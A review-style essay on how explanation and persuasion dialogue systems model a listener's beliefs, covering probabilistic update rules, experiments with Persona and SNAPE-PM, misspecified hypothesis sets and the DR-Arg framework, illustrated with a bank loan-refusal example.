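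Even the equal starting probabilities are not fully neutral. Each basic statement starts at 0.5, but an argument that needs two of them to be true starts at 0.25, and one that needs three starts at 0.125. So before the user has said anything, the system estimates that she finds long arguments less believable than short ones. The equal start also treats the statements as unrelated, as if someone with a low income were no more likely than anyone else to have looked for a guarantor.

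### Replacing a belief or adding to it

The update that Tang and colleagues describe as Bayesian is Jeffrey's rule, which differs from the usual Bayesian method. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed it for evidence that changes a belief without making anything certain. The formula divides the probability of each world that fits the argument by the old total for those worlds, then multiplies it by p. Their new total is therefore exactly p, whatever the argument's earlier probability was.

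*Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) gives the condition under which the rule is valid. The evidence may change the probability of each group of worlds, but not the relative probabilities of the worlds within a group. In the loan case, the two groups are the worlds that fit the bank's argument and the worlds that do not. Within the first group, "guarantor" and "no guarantor" must stay equally probable after the applicant hears the argument. The condition would fail if her brother had promised to act as guarantor if her income was too low, because news about her income would then also be evidence about whether she has a guarantor.

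The main alternative comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's method multiplies the probabilities of the fitting worlds by one number and those of the other worlds by another, then rescales them all so that they add up to 1. The earlier belief therefore still counts. (The earlier calculation that raised the applicant's belief in A from 0.3 to 0.63 follows Pearl's method. The formula in the 2024 paper is Jeffrey's rule, and would have raised it to 0.8.)

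*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares the two methods with a medical example. One person in a hundred has a disease. The test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 5% of people who do not. A doctor reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure that it was positive. A clear positive would put the probability of disease at about 15%, and a clear negative at about 0.1%. Jeffrey's rule adds 80% of the first figure to 20% of the second, which gives 12%. Pearl's method gives 3%, because it also takes into account that positive results are rare.

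Jacobs suggests that Jeffrey's rule suits corrections, where the new figure describes how things now stand, while Pearl's method suits evidence that adds to what one already knew. The difference matters for Persona because a listener's rating could be either kind of information. Suppose the applicant already gives the bank's argument for the refusal a probability of 0.9, and the bank then supports it with her payslips. She finds them fairly good support and gives a rating that converts to 0.67. If she means that her overall belief is now 0.67, Jeffrey's rule correctly lowers it. If she is rating only the new support, her belief should rise, and Pearl's method would raise it to about 0.95, whereas Jeffrey's rule would lead the system to conclude that the payslips had made her less convinced.

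The wording of the question could make clear which of these a user means. A system could ask "After hearing this, how likely do you think it is that the bank is right?" to get an overall belief, or "How good is this argument?" to get a rating of the argument alone. Participants in the 2024 study rated their trust in the argument, which people could interpret either way. When the user has reported an overall belief, replacing the old estimate is reasonable, because she knows her own mind better than the system can estimate it. Jacobs mentions a design for communicating agents that, for a similar reason, deliberately replaces one agent's belief with another's.

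Jeffrey's rule also makes the order of the arguments matter. In the table, the bank spoke first, and the applicant's final belief that the refusal was right was 0.18. If she had spoken first, with the same two probabilities, it would have been 0.69. Pearl's method gives 0.38 in either order. Arguments and counterarguments often provide uncertain evidence that is incompatible, and *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) warns that the second of two such pieces of evidence can overwrite the first.

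Some philosophers do not regard this as a flaw. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends the rule by arguing that swapping the figures is different from swapping the experiences behind them. An applicant who had just argued for her guarantor would probably have given the bank's argument less than 0.67, so the gap between 0.18 and 0.69 exaggerates the problem. Jacobs adds that people are sensitive to order too, since "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice" suggests a different story from "Bob visits Alice; Alice is pregnant".

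This defence works for the latest rating, which the user has just given, but is weaker for the earlier ones. After the applicant's reply, the system puts her belief in the bank's argument at 0.15. Her belief had to drop somewhat because the two arguments cannot both be right, but she never gave that figure. In a longer dialogue, most of the user model consists of figures like this one, which the system could check only by asking her again.

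### Did it predict what people thought?

*Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* reports the first experiment with the method. The researchers recruited 150 people online and kept the data from 143. A chatbot argued about whether an invented venue would suit a company's team-building event. In each round, participants rated their trust in its argument on a four-step scale, then picked one of five prepared counterarguments. They could stop after two rounds or continue to a third. After each round, they ranked four perspectives on the venue from most to least likely, and the system tried to predict that ranking from its probabilities.

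The researchers scored the predictions by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The full method scored at least 0.75 in 55% of cases, and a version with Jeffrey's rule but no weighting curve did so in 50%. Two other versions used a cruder update, which gave every fitting world the same probability regardless of its history. They reached 0.75 in 46% of cases, both with the curve and without it. Both parts of the method therefore seem to have helped a little. The comparison does not show how much of the success came from learning about individuals, because no baseline predicted the same ranking for everybody. The participants' rankings may have been similar anyway, since they all heard about the same venue from the same chatbot.

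The system also inferred how sure participants were of their counterarguments from wording the researchers had written, rather than measuring it directly. An argument that began "I am confident that" counted as 0.9, and one with "There's a possibility that" as 0.5. If a participant chose an argument because it mentioned the catering, the system still assigned them the confidence level of its wording.

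The paper presents rising trust as a second success. Among people who did three rounds, average trust went from 0.51 to 0.55 to 0.66. But each round had a different argument, the later ones may have been better, and there was no comparison group. The system also did not use what it had learned to choose its arguments, so the learning cannot have caused the increase.

Tang and colleagues' experiment with Persona was larger and longer. They kept 184 of the 200 people they recruited. The topic was again a fictional venue. Participants went through up to five rounds, choosing from three prepared counterarguments in each, and stated their confidence directly. They again ranked four perspectives. The table compares Persona with the better of Hunter's methods for updating beliefs, showing the share of participants whose ranking each predicted with a correlation of at least 0.75.

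| | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 37.5% | 46.7% |
| Hunter's better method | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| Random guessing, no ties | about 17% | about 17% |

The last row follows from the formula for the correlation, which for four items is 1 − D/10, where D is the sum of the squared differences between the two rankings. Swapping two neighbouring items gives D = 2 and a correlation of 0.8. The next smallest error, two separate swaps of neighbours, gives D = 4 and a correlation of 0.6. A prediction therefore passes only if it is exactly right or has one pair of neighbours swapped. There is one correct ranking and there are three with a single such swap, so four of the 24 possible rankings pass, or 16.7%.

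Persona starts with no information about a person, yet it did much better than guessing and beat Hunter's method by 13 percentage points in round 2 and 11 in round 5. It still failed for more than half the participants after five rounds, even though they had told it how confident they were each time. Hunter's method improved by about as much as Persona between rounds 2 and 5, so most of the improvement probably came from the longer dialogue rather than the update method.

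It is harder to tell which parts of Persona produce its advantage. Its gain over simpler versions of itself was not statistically significant in round 5, and neither was its gain over plain updating in estimating people's beliefs in particular arguments (p = 0.569). A larger study might still find a small benefit from the weighting curve. But a designer who wants to learn a user's beliefs has reason to try the plain update first, because it needs no grid search and no extra questions to fit the curve.

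The test is limited because the researchers wrote the four perspectives. A participant whose main worry was the journey home could only rank four views that might not mention it. A good prediction shows that the system identified which of those views she found most likely. That helps in choosing an explanation, but it is much less than knowing what she believes about the venue. The number of possible worlds also doubles with each basic statement, reaching about a million with 20. Five rounds provide only a handful of ratings, so in a realistic case nearly all the probabilities would depend on the equal starting values and the update rule.

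### Using the learned model to explain

Persona estimated what the participants believed, but Tang and colleagues did not use the estimates to select an explanation. Their results therefore concern the user model's accuracy and do not show whether an accurate model leads to better explanations.

In the loan case, the applicant's estimated belief that she has a guarantor is 0.89 after her reply, so the bank's next step should be to talk about the guarantor. Persona could also supply the weights that the probabilistic version of model reconciliation assumes. But Persona updates its estimates only after she responds, and the bank would still have to predict her response to an argument she has not yet heard. It could use her current belief in the argument's premises as a guess. The system would have no estimate to use, however, if the argument were that her guarantor has written to withdraw,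 because the three basic statements do not cover that.

Vasileiou and colleagues, who include two of Persona's designers, later suggested that an AI system could learn the norms of a profession from people's objections and corrections in dialogue. These norms might include the standard of proof in law or the level of risk that doctors accept. Unlike Persona, which adapts to one person, the system would adapt to the field its users work in.

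*SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) presents a system that uses a learned user model to choose its next explanation, though it explains the board game Quarto and does not exchange arguments. The user model has two parts. One part estimates how well the user has understood each fact about the game. The other estimates her expertise, cognitive load (how much of her working memory is in use), attentiveness and cooperativeness. Each of these four can be low, medium or high, and the system updates their probabilities after every turn.

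The system uses the first part of the model mainly to choose what to say next, and the second to choose how to say it. It might tell an experienced player that in Quarto, unlike in chess, your opponent picks your next piece, but leave out the comparison with chess for a beginner. If the listener does not seem to have understood, the system can paraphrase, give an example or add detail. It searches through possible continuations of the dialogue for the moves that should improve her understanding most, and sets up the search again whenever the user model changes.

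The evidence behind the four features is indirect. The system infers expertise from how often the user gives positive feedback, because participants in an earlier study who considered themselves experts gave more of it. A beginner who clicks the smiling face after every sentence out of politeness could therefore be mistaken for an expert and given comparisons to games she has never played.

Robrecht and colleagues first tested the system on five simulated listeners, and it developed a different strategy for each. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) then reports a test with 199 people in three groups. The first group got a fixed explanation that stated every fact once and allowed no feedback. The second group could click on faces and type questions, and the system tracked what they had understood but kept the other four features at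 preset values. For the third group, the system learned all five features. Everyone then took a 32-item test on the rules and on situations in the game.

| | Average number of turns | General understanding, compared with fixed explanation | Deep understanding, compared with fixed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed explanation | 80 | | |
| Learns understanding only | 147 | not significantly better (p = 0.194) | not significantly better (p = 0.238) |
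| Learns all features | 146 | better (p = 0.028) | better (p = 0.036) |

Only the system with the full user model beat the fixed explanation. Its users could also ask questions and got nearly twice as many turns, many of which repeated the same facts, so the comparison favours it for reasons unrelated to the user model. People might have learned just as much from a fixed explanation that made every point twice.

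The comparison between the second and third groups is more informative because both could give feedback and had about the same number of turns. They differed in whether the user model of expertise, cognitive load, attentiveness and cooperativeness was predetermined, as in the second group, or learned, as in the third. The third group scored higher, but the difference was not significant. Learning those features may have helped, though with roughly 66 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or produced a small difference by chance.

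Participants did not clearly prefer the adaptive explanations either. Those who got them felt more in control than those who got the fixed explanation, but found the explanations less consistent. The fully adaptive version also got lower ratings for structure and relevance. Sometimes the system interpreted a user's question correctly but explained something else first, because it estimated that she was not ready for the answer. It did not tell her why, so it seemed to her that it had ignored her question.

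## What happens when the true listener was never considered

A system that learns about its listener still chooses from a hypothesis set, the list of possible listeners that its designers drew up. In *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, Black and Hunter (2015) found that when the real listener is not on that list, a system that learns more from her replies can do worse than one that learns less.

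### Three ways to decide when to give up

In Black and Hunter's dialogues, a persuader tries to get a responder to accept a claim. It asserts one statement at a time, in an order it chose beforehand. After each statement, the responder ends the dialogue if she now accepts the claim and passes if she does not. Each member of the hypothesis set is a collection of statements she might believe at the start. The scenario is "accurate" if the hypothesis set includes her actual position at the start.

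Black and Hunter compare three persuaders, which differ only in when they stop:

- An exhaustive persuader ignores the hypothesis set and continues until it succeeds or runs out of statements.
- A basic persuader adds each statement it asserts to every member of the hypothesis set. It stops when none of its remaining statements could bring any member to accept the claim.
- A smart persuader does the same but also learns from passes. When the responder passes, it removes every member that would already have accepted the claim.

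In an accurate scenario, all three persuaders succeed or fail together. The responder's behaviour always fits her real position, so that position stays in the set and the persuader continues for as long as success is possible. The smart persuader's dialogue is never longer than the basic one's, which is never longer than the exhaustive one's. With five statements, a failed dialogue lasts 13 moves in total with an exhaustive persuader, but a smart one may stop much earlier.

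If the scenario is not accurate, all three may still succeed, but the exhaustive persuader can also succeed where the others fail. In one of the paper's examples, the responder holds a belief that the persuader has never heard of. One statement would convince her, but it would convince nobody in the hypothesis set, so the basic and smart persuaders both stop before asserting anything. The basic persuader can also succeed where the smart one fails. The reverse never happens in either comparison.

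### One statement too early

Black and Hunter prove that the smart persuader can do worse than the basic one with a small example in letters. The letters can stand for statements in the loan case:

- a: Her income is below the limit.
- b: Applicants below the limit need both a guarantor and savings.
- c: A manager promised her the loan.
- d: Her guarantor has withdrawn.
- e: Her savings are too small.

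The claim is that the refusal is right. A listener accepts it if she believes a, b and at least one of d and e, unless she also believes c. (In the paper the persuader holds c too, and {b, c} also supports the claim, but neither point affects this dialogue.)

The applicant believes {a, b}. She knows her income is low and knows what the rule requires, but thinks she has both the guarantor and the savings. The bank considers only {b, e}, {b, d} and {c}. It plans to assert a first and e second. The table follows the smart persuader.

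| | At the start | After the bank asserts a | After she passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | {b, e} | {a, b, e}, would accept | removed |
| Second candidate | {b, d} | {a, b, d}, would accept | removed |
| Third candidate | {c} | {a, c}, would not accept | {a, c} |
| Real applicant | {a, b} | {a, b}, does not accept | {a, b} |

The applicant already knew a, so hearing it changes nothing and she passes. Either of the first two candidates would have accepted the refusal at this point, so the smart persuader removes both. Only the candidate {a, c} remains, and the bank has no answer to the manager's promise, so it gives up. Its next statement would have been e, which would have convinced her.

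The basic persuader ignores the pass, goes on to e and succeeds. Its reason for continuing is poor, because the candidate listeners that keep it going are people who would already have agreed. The smart persuader reasons correctly from its hypothesis set, but it removes the two candidates who share a belief with the applicant and keeps the one who shares none.

The setting limits how far this result generalizes. Because the order of the statements is fixed, the persuader cannot use what it learns to pick a better argument. It uses the user model only to decide when to stop, so learning can save time or cause a failure but cannot produce additional successes. A system that also used the model to choose its arguments might gain more from learning than it lost.

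The responder is also simpler than a real person. She believes everything the persuader asserts and reports honestly whether she accepts the claim. A real applicant might pass because she doubts the income figure or wants to check her payslips. The smart persuader could then rule out her true position even if the designers had included it.

### Growing confident in a wrong answer

A system that uses probabilities can become sure of a wrong candidate, even though it does not have to delete any. Suppose a user accepts half of all arguments that cite other customers' experiences. The system considers only two acceptance rates for them, 0.9 and 0.2, and initially treats the two as equally likely.

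By Bayes' rule, each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of 0.2 by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. Each rejection multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. One of each multiplies the odds by 16/9. After 20 typical replies, ten of each kind, the odds are

(16/9)¹⁰ ≈ 315 to 1.

The system now assigns a probability of 99.7% to a rate of 0.2, although the true rate is 0.5. After 40 such replies, the odds in favor of 0.2 are about 99,000 to 1.

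The statistician Robert Berk worked out the general case in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). He proved that, under certain conditions, the probabilities eventually concentrate on a particular subset of the hypotheses. If the true hypothesis is on the list, that subset contains only the true hypothesis. Otherwise, the subset may contain several hypotheses, and the probabilities may keep shifting among them.

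Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe where the probability collects in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data on average. For a true rate p and a hypothetical rate q, it is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.5, the divergence is 0.22 for the hypothesis of 0.2 and 0.51 for 0.9, so belief moves towards 0.2. The hypothesis with the smallest divergence is not always the one numerically closest to the true rate. A true rate of 0.57 is closer to 0.9, but belief would still settle on 0.2, because a rate of 0.9 makes rejections so improbable. The two hypotheses tie at a true rate of about 0.58, where the odds would keep drifting back and forth however long the dialogue lasted.

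A system that believed the rate was 0.2 would probably stop using these arguments, and would then get no more of the replies that could have shown the belief was wrong. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study such learners, whose actions affect what they observe, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*.

The basic persuader's success has a parallel among probabilistic learners. Bervoets, Faure and Renou start from Berk's setting and identify a way that a learner may benefit from departing from Bayes' rule, even without an opponent. This is a reason to distrust strong conclusions drawn from a list that may omit the true listener, but a system that ignored its users' replies would lose the benefit of learning when the list was right.

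### Why nobody notices

In the example with five statements, the bank tells the applicant something she already knew but never tells her that her savings are too small. She cannot complain about the omission, because she does not know that the bank had anything more to say.

People are poor at noticing such gaps. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. This second group rated its information as highly as the control group did and was slightly more confident in its recommendations (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

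Reading only half the arguments strongly affected what people recommended. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. That share was 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments against. Some of these participants then read the other side, and about a third of them changed their recommendation. Users in a survey could therefore rate an explanation as sufficient even though it left out something decisive.

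Some people do look for information that an explanation lacks. One question in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) is whether they then recognise that it is missing or invent assumptions to fill the gap. An applicant who guesses that the bank dislikes landlords, for example, may also stop asking for the missing information.

Menus also hide the problem from designers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* compares two versions of a question, asked after the 2008 US presidential election, about which issue had mattered most to voters. When interviewers read out five issues but let voters name another, only 8% did so. When voters answered in their own words, 43% named something outside the five. Most people with an unlisted answer seem to have settled for a listed one when they heard the list. The share naming the economy was 58% with the list and 35% without it.

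An argumentation system that has users choose from a list would treat the answers they settled for as evidence of what they believe. Its predictions could also look accurate if researchers tested them against choices from another list, such as the four perspectives that participants ranked in the test of Persona. Such a test cannot reveal a view missing from both lists.

### Leaving room for "other"

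Designers can add a hypothesis, "other", that stands for everything they have not thought of. In the example with acceptance rates, suppose they give "other" a starting probability of 1%, spread evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. They divide the remaining 99% equally between 0.9 and 0.2. After the same 20 replies, "other" has a probability of 32%, and after 40 it has 97%. With a starting probability of 10%, it would have reached 84% after 20 replies.

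The starting figure therefore matters in a short dialogue, and people tend to set such figures too low. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each reason caused, including "all other problems". Some students saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. If they had allowed for these omissions, the share for "other" would have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled, and the students attributed more failures to the remaining branches.

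Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did almost as badly. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. Designers of user models are probably in the same position as the mechanics, so they should give "other" more weight than seems natural.

The calculation above could also cover every possible rate, because all rates lie between 0 and 1. Most user models lack this advantage. Nobody can list every objection to a loan refusal, for example. Adding the hypothesis "she has some other objection" helps little, because a hypothesis gains or loses probability through its predictions, and this one hardly predicts which arguments she will accept. Even if it becomes more probable, the bank learns only that it has missed an objection.

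### Checking predictions against replies

Another approach is to test whether the favoured hypothesis predicts the replies well, rather than whether it predicts them better than its rivals. If the true rate were 0.2, ten or more acceptances in 20 replies would happen only about 0.26% of the time, so a simple test would reject that hypothesis even though the system gave it a probability of 99.7%.

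Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed such a test for agents whose behaviour may change from one step to the next. Their algorithm generates actions from the hypothesis, scores how well those actions fit it, and checks whether the real actions get a similar score. If the difference would be very improbable under the hypothesis, the algorithm rejects it, and the system can switch to a default plan. In simulations of 10,000 steps with randomly generated behaviours, the best versions of the algorithm were right almost all the time.

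They did worse with agents that reacted to the other agent's actions. A wrong hypothesis could survive because it was wrong only about reactions that nobody had provoked. Accuracy improved when the testing agent acted at random and so saw more of the other's behaviour. Similarly, a bank that discusses only income can confirm its predictions about income but still be wrong about what the applicant thinks of guarantors.

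Dialogues with people are also far shorter than 10,000 steps. If a user accepted three of six arguments, the test could not reject an acceptance rate of 0.2, because that rate would produce at least three acceptances about 10% of the time. A company could pool replies from many users, which would show that its hypothesis set fitted people badly in general, but not which users it had misread.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) build the check into the learning itself. Their robot arm learns what a person wants from how she moves it. For each goal it considers, the robot gives a movement a probability proportional to exp(−βC), where C is the movement's cost under that goal. A high β means the person's movements fit the goal closely, and a β of 0 means they look random. The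 robot estimates β along with the goal. If β is low for every goal, none of them explains the movement, and the robot largely keeps its earlier beliefs instead of learning something false.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which was one of the goals the robot considered, it had high confidence in the right goal for ten of the twelve movements. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of those goals, it had low confidence in every goal. But from a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot assigned high confidence to the goal of protecting the laptop.

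The same could happen at the bank. An applicant who worries about privacy may reject every argument that mentions her account statements, and the system may infer that she disputes her income. Her replies fit that hypothesis well, so the check finds nothing wrong. Bobu and colleagues suggest more varied input to tell such cases apart. The bank could offer an argument about her income that does not involve her statements and see whether she rejects that too.

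In Black and Hunter's dialogues, a check would sometimes require no extra work. In another of their examples, the smart persuader removes every member of its hypothesis set. If the responder is honest and trusting, this proves that the set never contained her real position. Under the paper's rule, the persuader then stops because no listener remains whom it could convince. But its next statement would have convinced her, so it would do better to treat an empty set as a fault in the set and continue. This change would not have helped the loan applicant, because her replies still fitted one candidate, {a, c}, and so the set was not empty.

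### Asking the listener

In her case, the bank could have ruled out all three candidates just by asking whether she already knew that her income was below the limit. She would have said yes, whereas none of the candidates believed a at the start. This was the most useful question to ask, but a system that picks questions only to choose between its hypotheses would never ask it, because every candidate would give the same answer. Black and Hunter suggest studying moves that ask about the responder's beliefs, which Hunter had already considered as a way to improve user models.

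An open question can reveal something the designers had not thought of. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2026) review its use in economics, where researchers ask people to explain in their own words why, for example, they do not invest in the stock market. Pew Research Center notes that pollsters sometimes ask an open question in a pilot study and use the most common answers to write the list of answer choices for the main survey. Designers of an argument menu could do the same, though the menu would still lack rare objections.

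Open questions take more effort to answer, and Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that more people skip them. An applicant who has just been refused a loan may not want to write a paragraph. The bank could let her pick from a menu, then ask whether anything else matters to her.

Free text helps only if the system can keep the new information in it. Suppose the applicant types that she will be on parental leave until March, so her current income is misleading. A language model could interpret this correctly and still map it to the nearest argument in the graph, "the income figure is wrong". She would then be limited to a menu of predefined arguments again, but without seeing it. To use her objection, the system has to add a new statement, connect it to the others and estimate how strongly she believes related statements.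 The earlier dialogue would have given Persona, for example, no information about the new statement.

### Falling back on a default

A system can also limit the damage without finding out what it has missed. Black and Hunter's exhaustive persuader does this by never using its user model to decide when to end the dialogue. This adds at most a few statements, a small burden compared with leaving an applicant without the reason for her refusal. A bank could use the model to order its reasons but give all the main ones before stopping. The applicant whom the bank wrongly assumed to know about the income limit would then have heard of it.

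A default explanation has to stay short. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) warns that listing everything an explanation leaves out would overwhelm people, and proposes adding a second explanation that addresses the wrong conclusions people are likely to draw from the first. Someone still has to predict those conclusions and may miss the ones an unusual listener would draw, but that listener at least receives the same main reasons as everyone else.

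## Explaining without a model of the listener

A bank could give an applicant its main reasons and use her questions to find out what else she needs to hear, instead of guessing beforehand. Researchers argued for this approach in the late 1980s and early 1990s while building expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice from hand-written knowledge.

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, complained that the expert systems of the time could not answer follow-up questions in context or clarify an explanation that the user had misunderstood. They proposed a system that used feedback from the user to guide its next explanation. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models*, argued against relying on a detailed user model, because writing one by hand for every user takes too long and is error-prone,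 and nobody can guarantee that the result is complete or correct.

Human experts can explain things without a model of the listener. In a conversation that Moore recorded, a student asks a teacher how to store the operators in a calculator program. The student answers one of the teacher's explanations with only "Oh... uh... uh...", and the teacher suggests another method. A teacher with a complete model of the student would have given a fuller explanation at the start. The conversation worked because the student could show that he was confused, even though he could not say why.

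### Answering "Huh?"

Moore and Paris built a system that gave advice on Lisp programs and could respond to such vague signals. To explain something, it looked for a strategy whose conditions were met. The conditions about programming had to hold, but the system could assume those about the user. If a strategy required the user to know a certain term, and the system had no record that she did, it could use the strategy anyway and note the assumption. When she signalled that she had not understood, the system used its notes to work out what had probably gone wrong.

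In one example, the system recommends replacing one command with a more general one, and the user asks why. The answer uses the term "generalized variables", and the user types "Huh?" The system then explains the term by starting from simple variables, which it treats as known to her because her program uses them. She types "Huh?" again, and it gives two examples based on commands in her program.

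This system still had a user model, which used stereotypes, such as the novice and the system developer, and inferred what users knew from their programs. Moore and Paris argued that mistakes in the model mattered less if users could ask for further explanation. But the model treated the user's knowledge as a subset of the system's. A bank's system built this way could define "guarantor" for an applicant who did not know the word, but it could not represent her belief that her guarantor would support her unless the system held that belief too.

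Alison Cawsey's EDGE system also combined the two approaches. It took the user's knowledge into account and updated itself through the interaction. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) discuss the system in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

### How much to guess

Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, was more sceptical about what a system could learn from a conversation. In one invented example, an elderly woman at a benefits office reports her pension to the penny and mentions small gifts from her priest. A system might conclude that she is honest and adjust how far it checks her answers, but she might just like being accurate.

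In another example, a customer asks a travel system about going to Istanbul by train. He may want to save money, enjoy trains or dislike flying. If the system guesses his reason wrongly, its answer will make no sense to him, but asking about his motives may irritate him. Sparck Jones suggests just listing the trains with their times, types and costs. The customer knows what he wants and can choose from the list.

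The paper separates facts that the system needs for its decision from everything else about the user. A bank has to know an applicant's income, so it should make every effort to get that right. It has less reason to infer whether she is anxious about debt, since the evidence will be weak and the bank can decide without it. *Tailoring output to the user*, a 1988 report by the same author, concluded that a system could tailor its output adequately using the dialogue and the information needed for the task, and called more ambitious modelling "both dangerous and unnecessary". These arguments rest on hypothetical dialogues rather than experiments, but the dialogues show how easily a sensible inference about a person can be wrong.

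### A dialogue with four moves

In these designs, the user can ask questions but has little scope to argue. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou and colleagues present DR-Arg, a framework in which both sides can present arguments and the explainer has no access to the user's knowledge base. The user starts every dialogue with a question, and the two sides then take turns according to the rules in the table.

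| Move | Who can make it | When it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Query | User | The statement is a premise of an argument the explainer has given. She has not asked about it before, and it does not follow from her knowledge base. |
| Support | Explainer | The user has just asked about the statement, and the explainer has an argument for it that it has not yet given. |
| Refute | Either | The other side has used the statement in an argument, and the speaker has a new counterargument. |
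| Understand | Either | The speaker has no other move. |

Each side can build a counterargument by combining its own knowledge base with anything the other has said. When several moves are available, the user chooses to refute rather than ask a question, and the explainer chooses to support rather than refute. If the explainer has several suitable arguments, it gives the one with the fewest premises.

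The paper's example uses the two small knowledge bases from the discussion of model reconciliation, in which the bank thinks the guarantor has withdrawn and the applicant thinks he has not. In the loan case, the dialogue runs as follows:

| | Speaker | Move | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant | Query | Why is the refusal right? |
| 2 | Bank | Support | Your income is below the limit, and the limit applies to this type of loan. |
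| 3 | Applicant | Refute | I have a guarantor, so the refusal is wrong. |
| 4 | Bank | Refute | He has withdrawn, so you have no guarantor. |
| 5 | Applicant | Query | Why do you think he has withdrawn? |
| 6 | Bank | Support | He sent us a letter of withdrawal. |
| 7 | Applicant | Refute | He promised to back me if my income was low. You say it is, so he did not send that letter. |
| 8 | Bank | Understand | |
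| 9 | Applicant | Understand | |

In the single-shot explanation for the same case, the bank told the applicant to stop believing that she had a guarantor, without giving a reason. Here she objects, and the bank gives its reason. Move 7 also reveals the disagreement about the letter that the single-shot explanation had created without the bank noticing. The applicant bases this objection partly on what the bank told her about her income.

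Under a strict reading of the rules, she cannot stop at move 9. She can say "understand" only when she has no questions left, and she has not yet asked why her income counts as below the limit or whether the limit applies to this loan. If she asked, the bank could only repeat the two statements, because it has no further reasons for them. The shorter version is closer to how people talk.

### Why success is guaranteed

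Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue ends. Both knowledge bases are finite and neither side can repeat itself, so the available moves eventually run out. A speaker with no other move can say "understand", so the dialogue cannot get stuck. However, the proof gives no practical limit on a dialogue's length, because a knowledge base with n statements has 2ⁿ subsets, any of which might supply the premises of an argument.

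A second theorem is that every dialogue that ends is successful, meaning that everything the user asked about follows from her updated knowledge base. The update adds premises from the explainer's arguments and removes any of the user's earlier statements that conflict with them, but it never removes the premises it has just added. Those premises entail the explainer's claims, so the updated knowledge base does too.

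The theorem therefore holds because the framework assumes that the user adopts whatever premises she needs. The proof that she understands the refusal does not use the rest of the dialogue. If the bank and the applicant had stopped after move 2, the same update would have made the refusal follow from her knowledge base. By this standard, a single-shot explanation also always succeeds.

Vasileiou and colleagues defend the assumption by defining the user's knowledge base as what she thinks the explainer knows, so she can adopt a premise without believing it. But this definition does not fit her objections. They draw on her guarantor's promise to her, which she believes but has no reason to think the bank knows about. If the knowledge base contains her own beliefs, move 7 makes sense, but she may well refuse to adopt the bank's premises. If it contains only what she thinks the bank believes,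 she can adopt the premises easily, but it is unclear why she would argue from it.

The update also discards her last objection. In the paper's calculation, she drops the rule she used to infer from the promise that he sent no letter. Yet her objection may be the most useful statement in the dialogue, because the bank could have filed another customer's letter under her name. The bank replies "understand", and no rule requires the bank to check.

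### Measuring understanding by similarity

To estimate how much the user has understood, Vasileiou and colleagues measure how similar the two knowledge bases have become. The score is the average of two fractions:

- 2 × (statements in both knowledge bases) / (statements in one + statements in the other)
- 2 × (basic statements that both settle in the same way) / (basic statements settled by one + those settled by the other)

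A knowledge base settles a basic statement if it entails that the statement is true or entails that it is false. At first the bank and the applicant share no statements and settle none in the same way, so the score is 0. After the dialogue, the applicant's knowledge base has nine statements, including all seven of the bank's. It settles seven basic statements, six of them as the bank does. The score is the average of 14/16 and 12/13, which is 0.90.

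The paper gives the single-shot explanation a score of 0.50, which seems to omit one consequence. If the refusal is right, and having a guarantor would make it wrong, then the applicant has no guarantor, which is also the bank's view. Including this consequence raises the score to 0.56.

The difference is still large, but it comes from how many statements the bank shared. In the dialogue, the bank shared all seven, and a printed list of the same seven would also have scored 0.90. Because the score rises with every shared statement, the single-shot method scores lower for keeping its explanations short.

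The simulations have the same problem. Vasileiou and colleagues generated pairs of knowledge bases in 16 sizes, from 200 to 800,000 statements, with four levels of conflict between the two in each pair. They ran each of the 64 combinations five times and averaged the results, some of which appear below.

| Statements | Level of conflict | Moves in the dialogue | Rise in similarity, dialogue | Rise in similarity, single-shot |
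|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 21 | 11.50% | 9.00% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.53% | 0.83% |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 109 | 6.72% | 0.59% |
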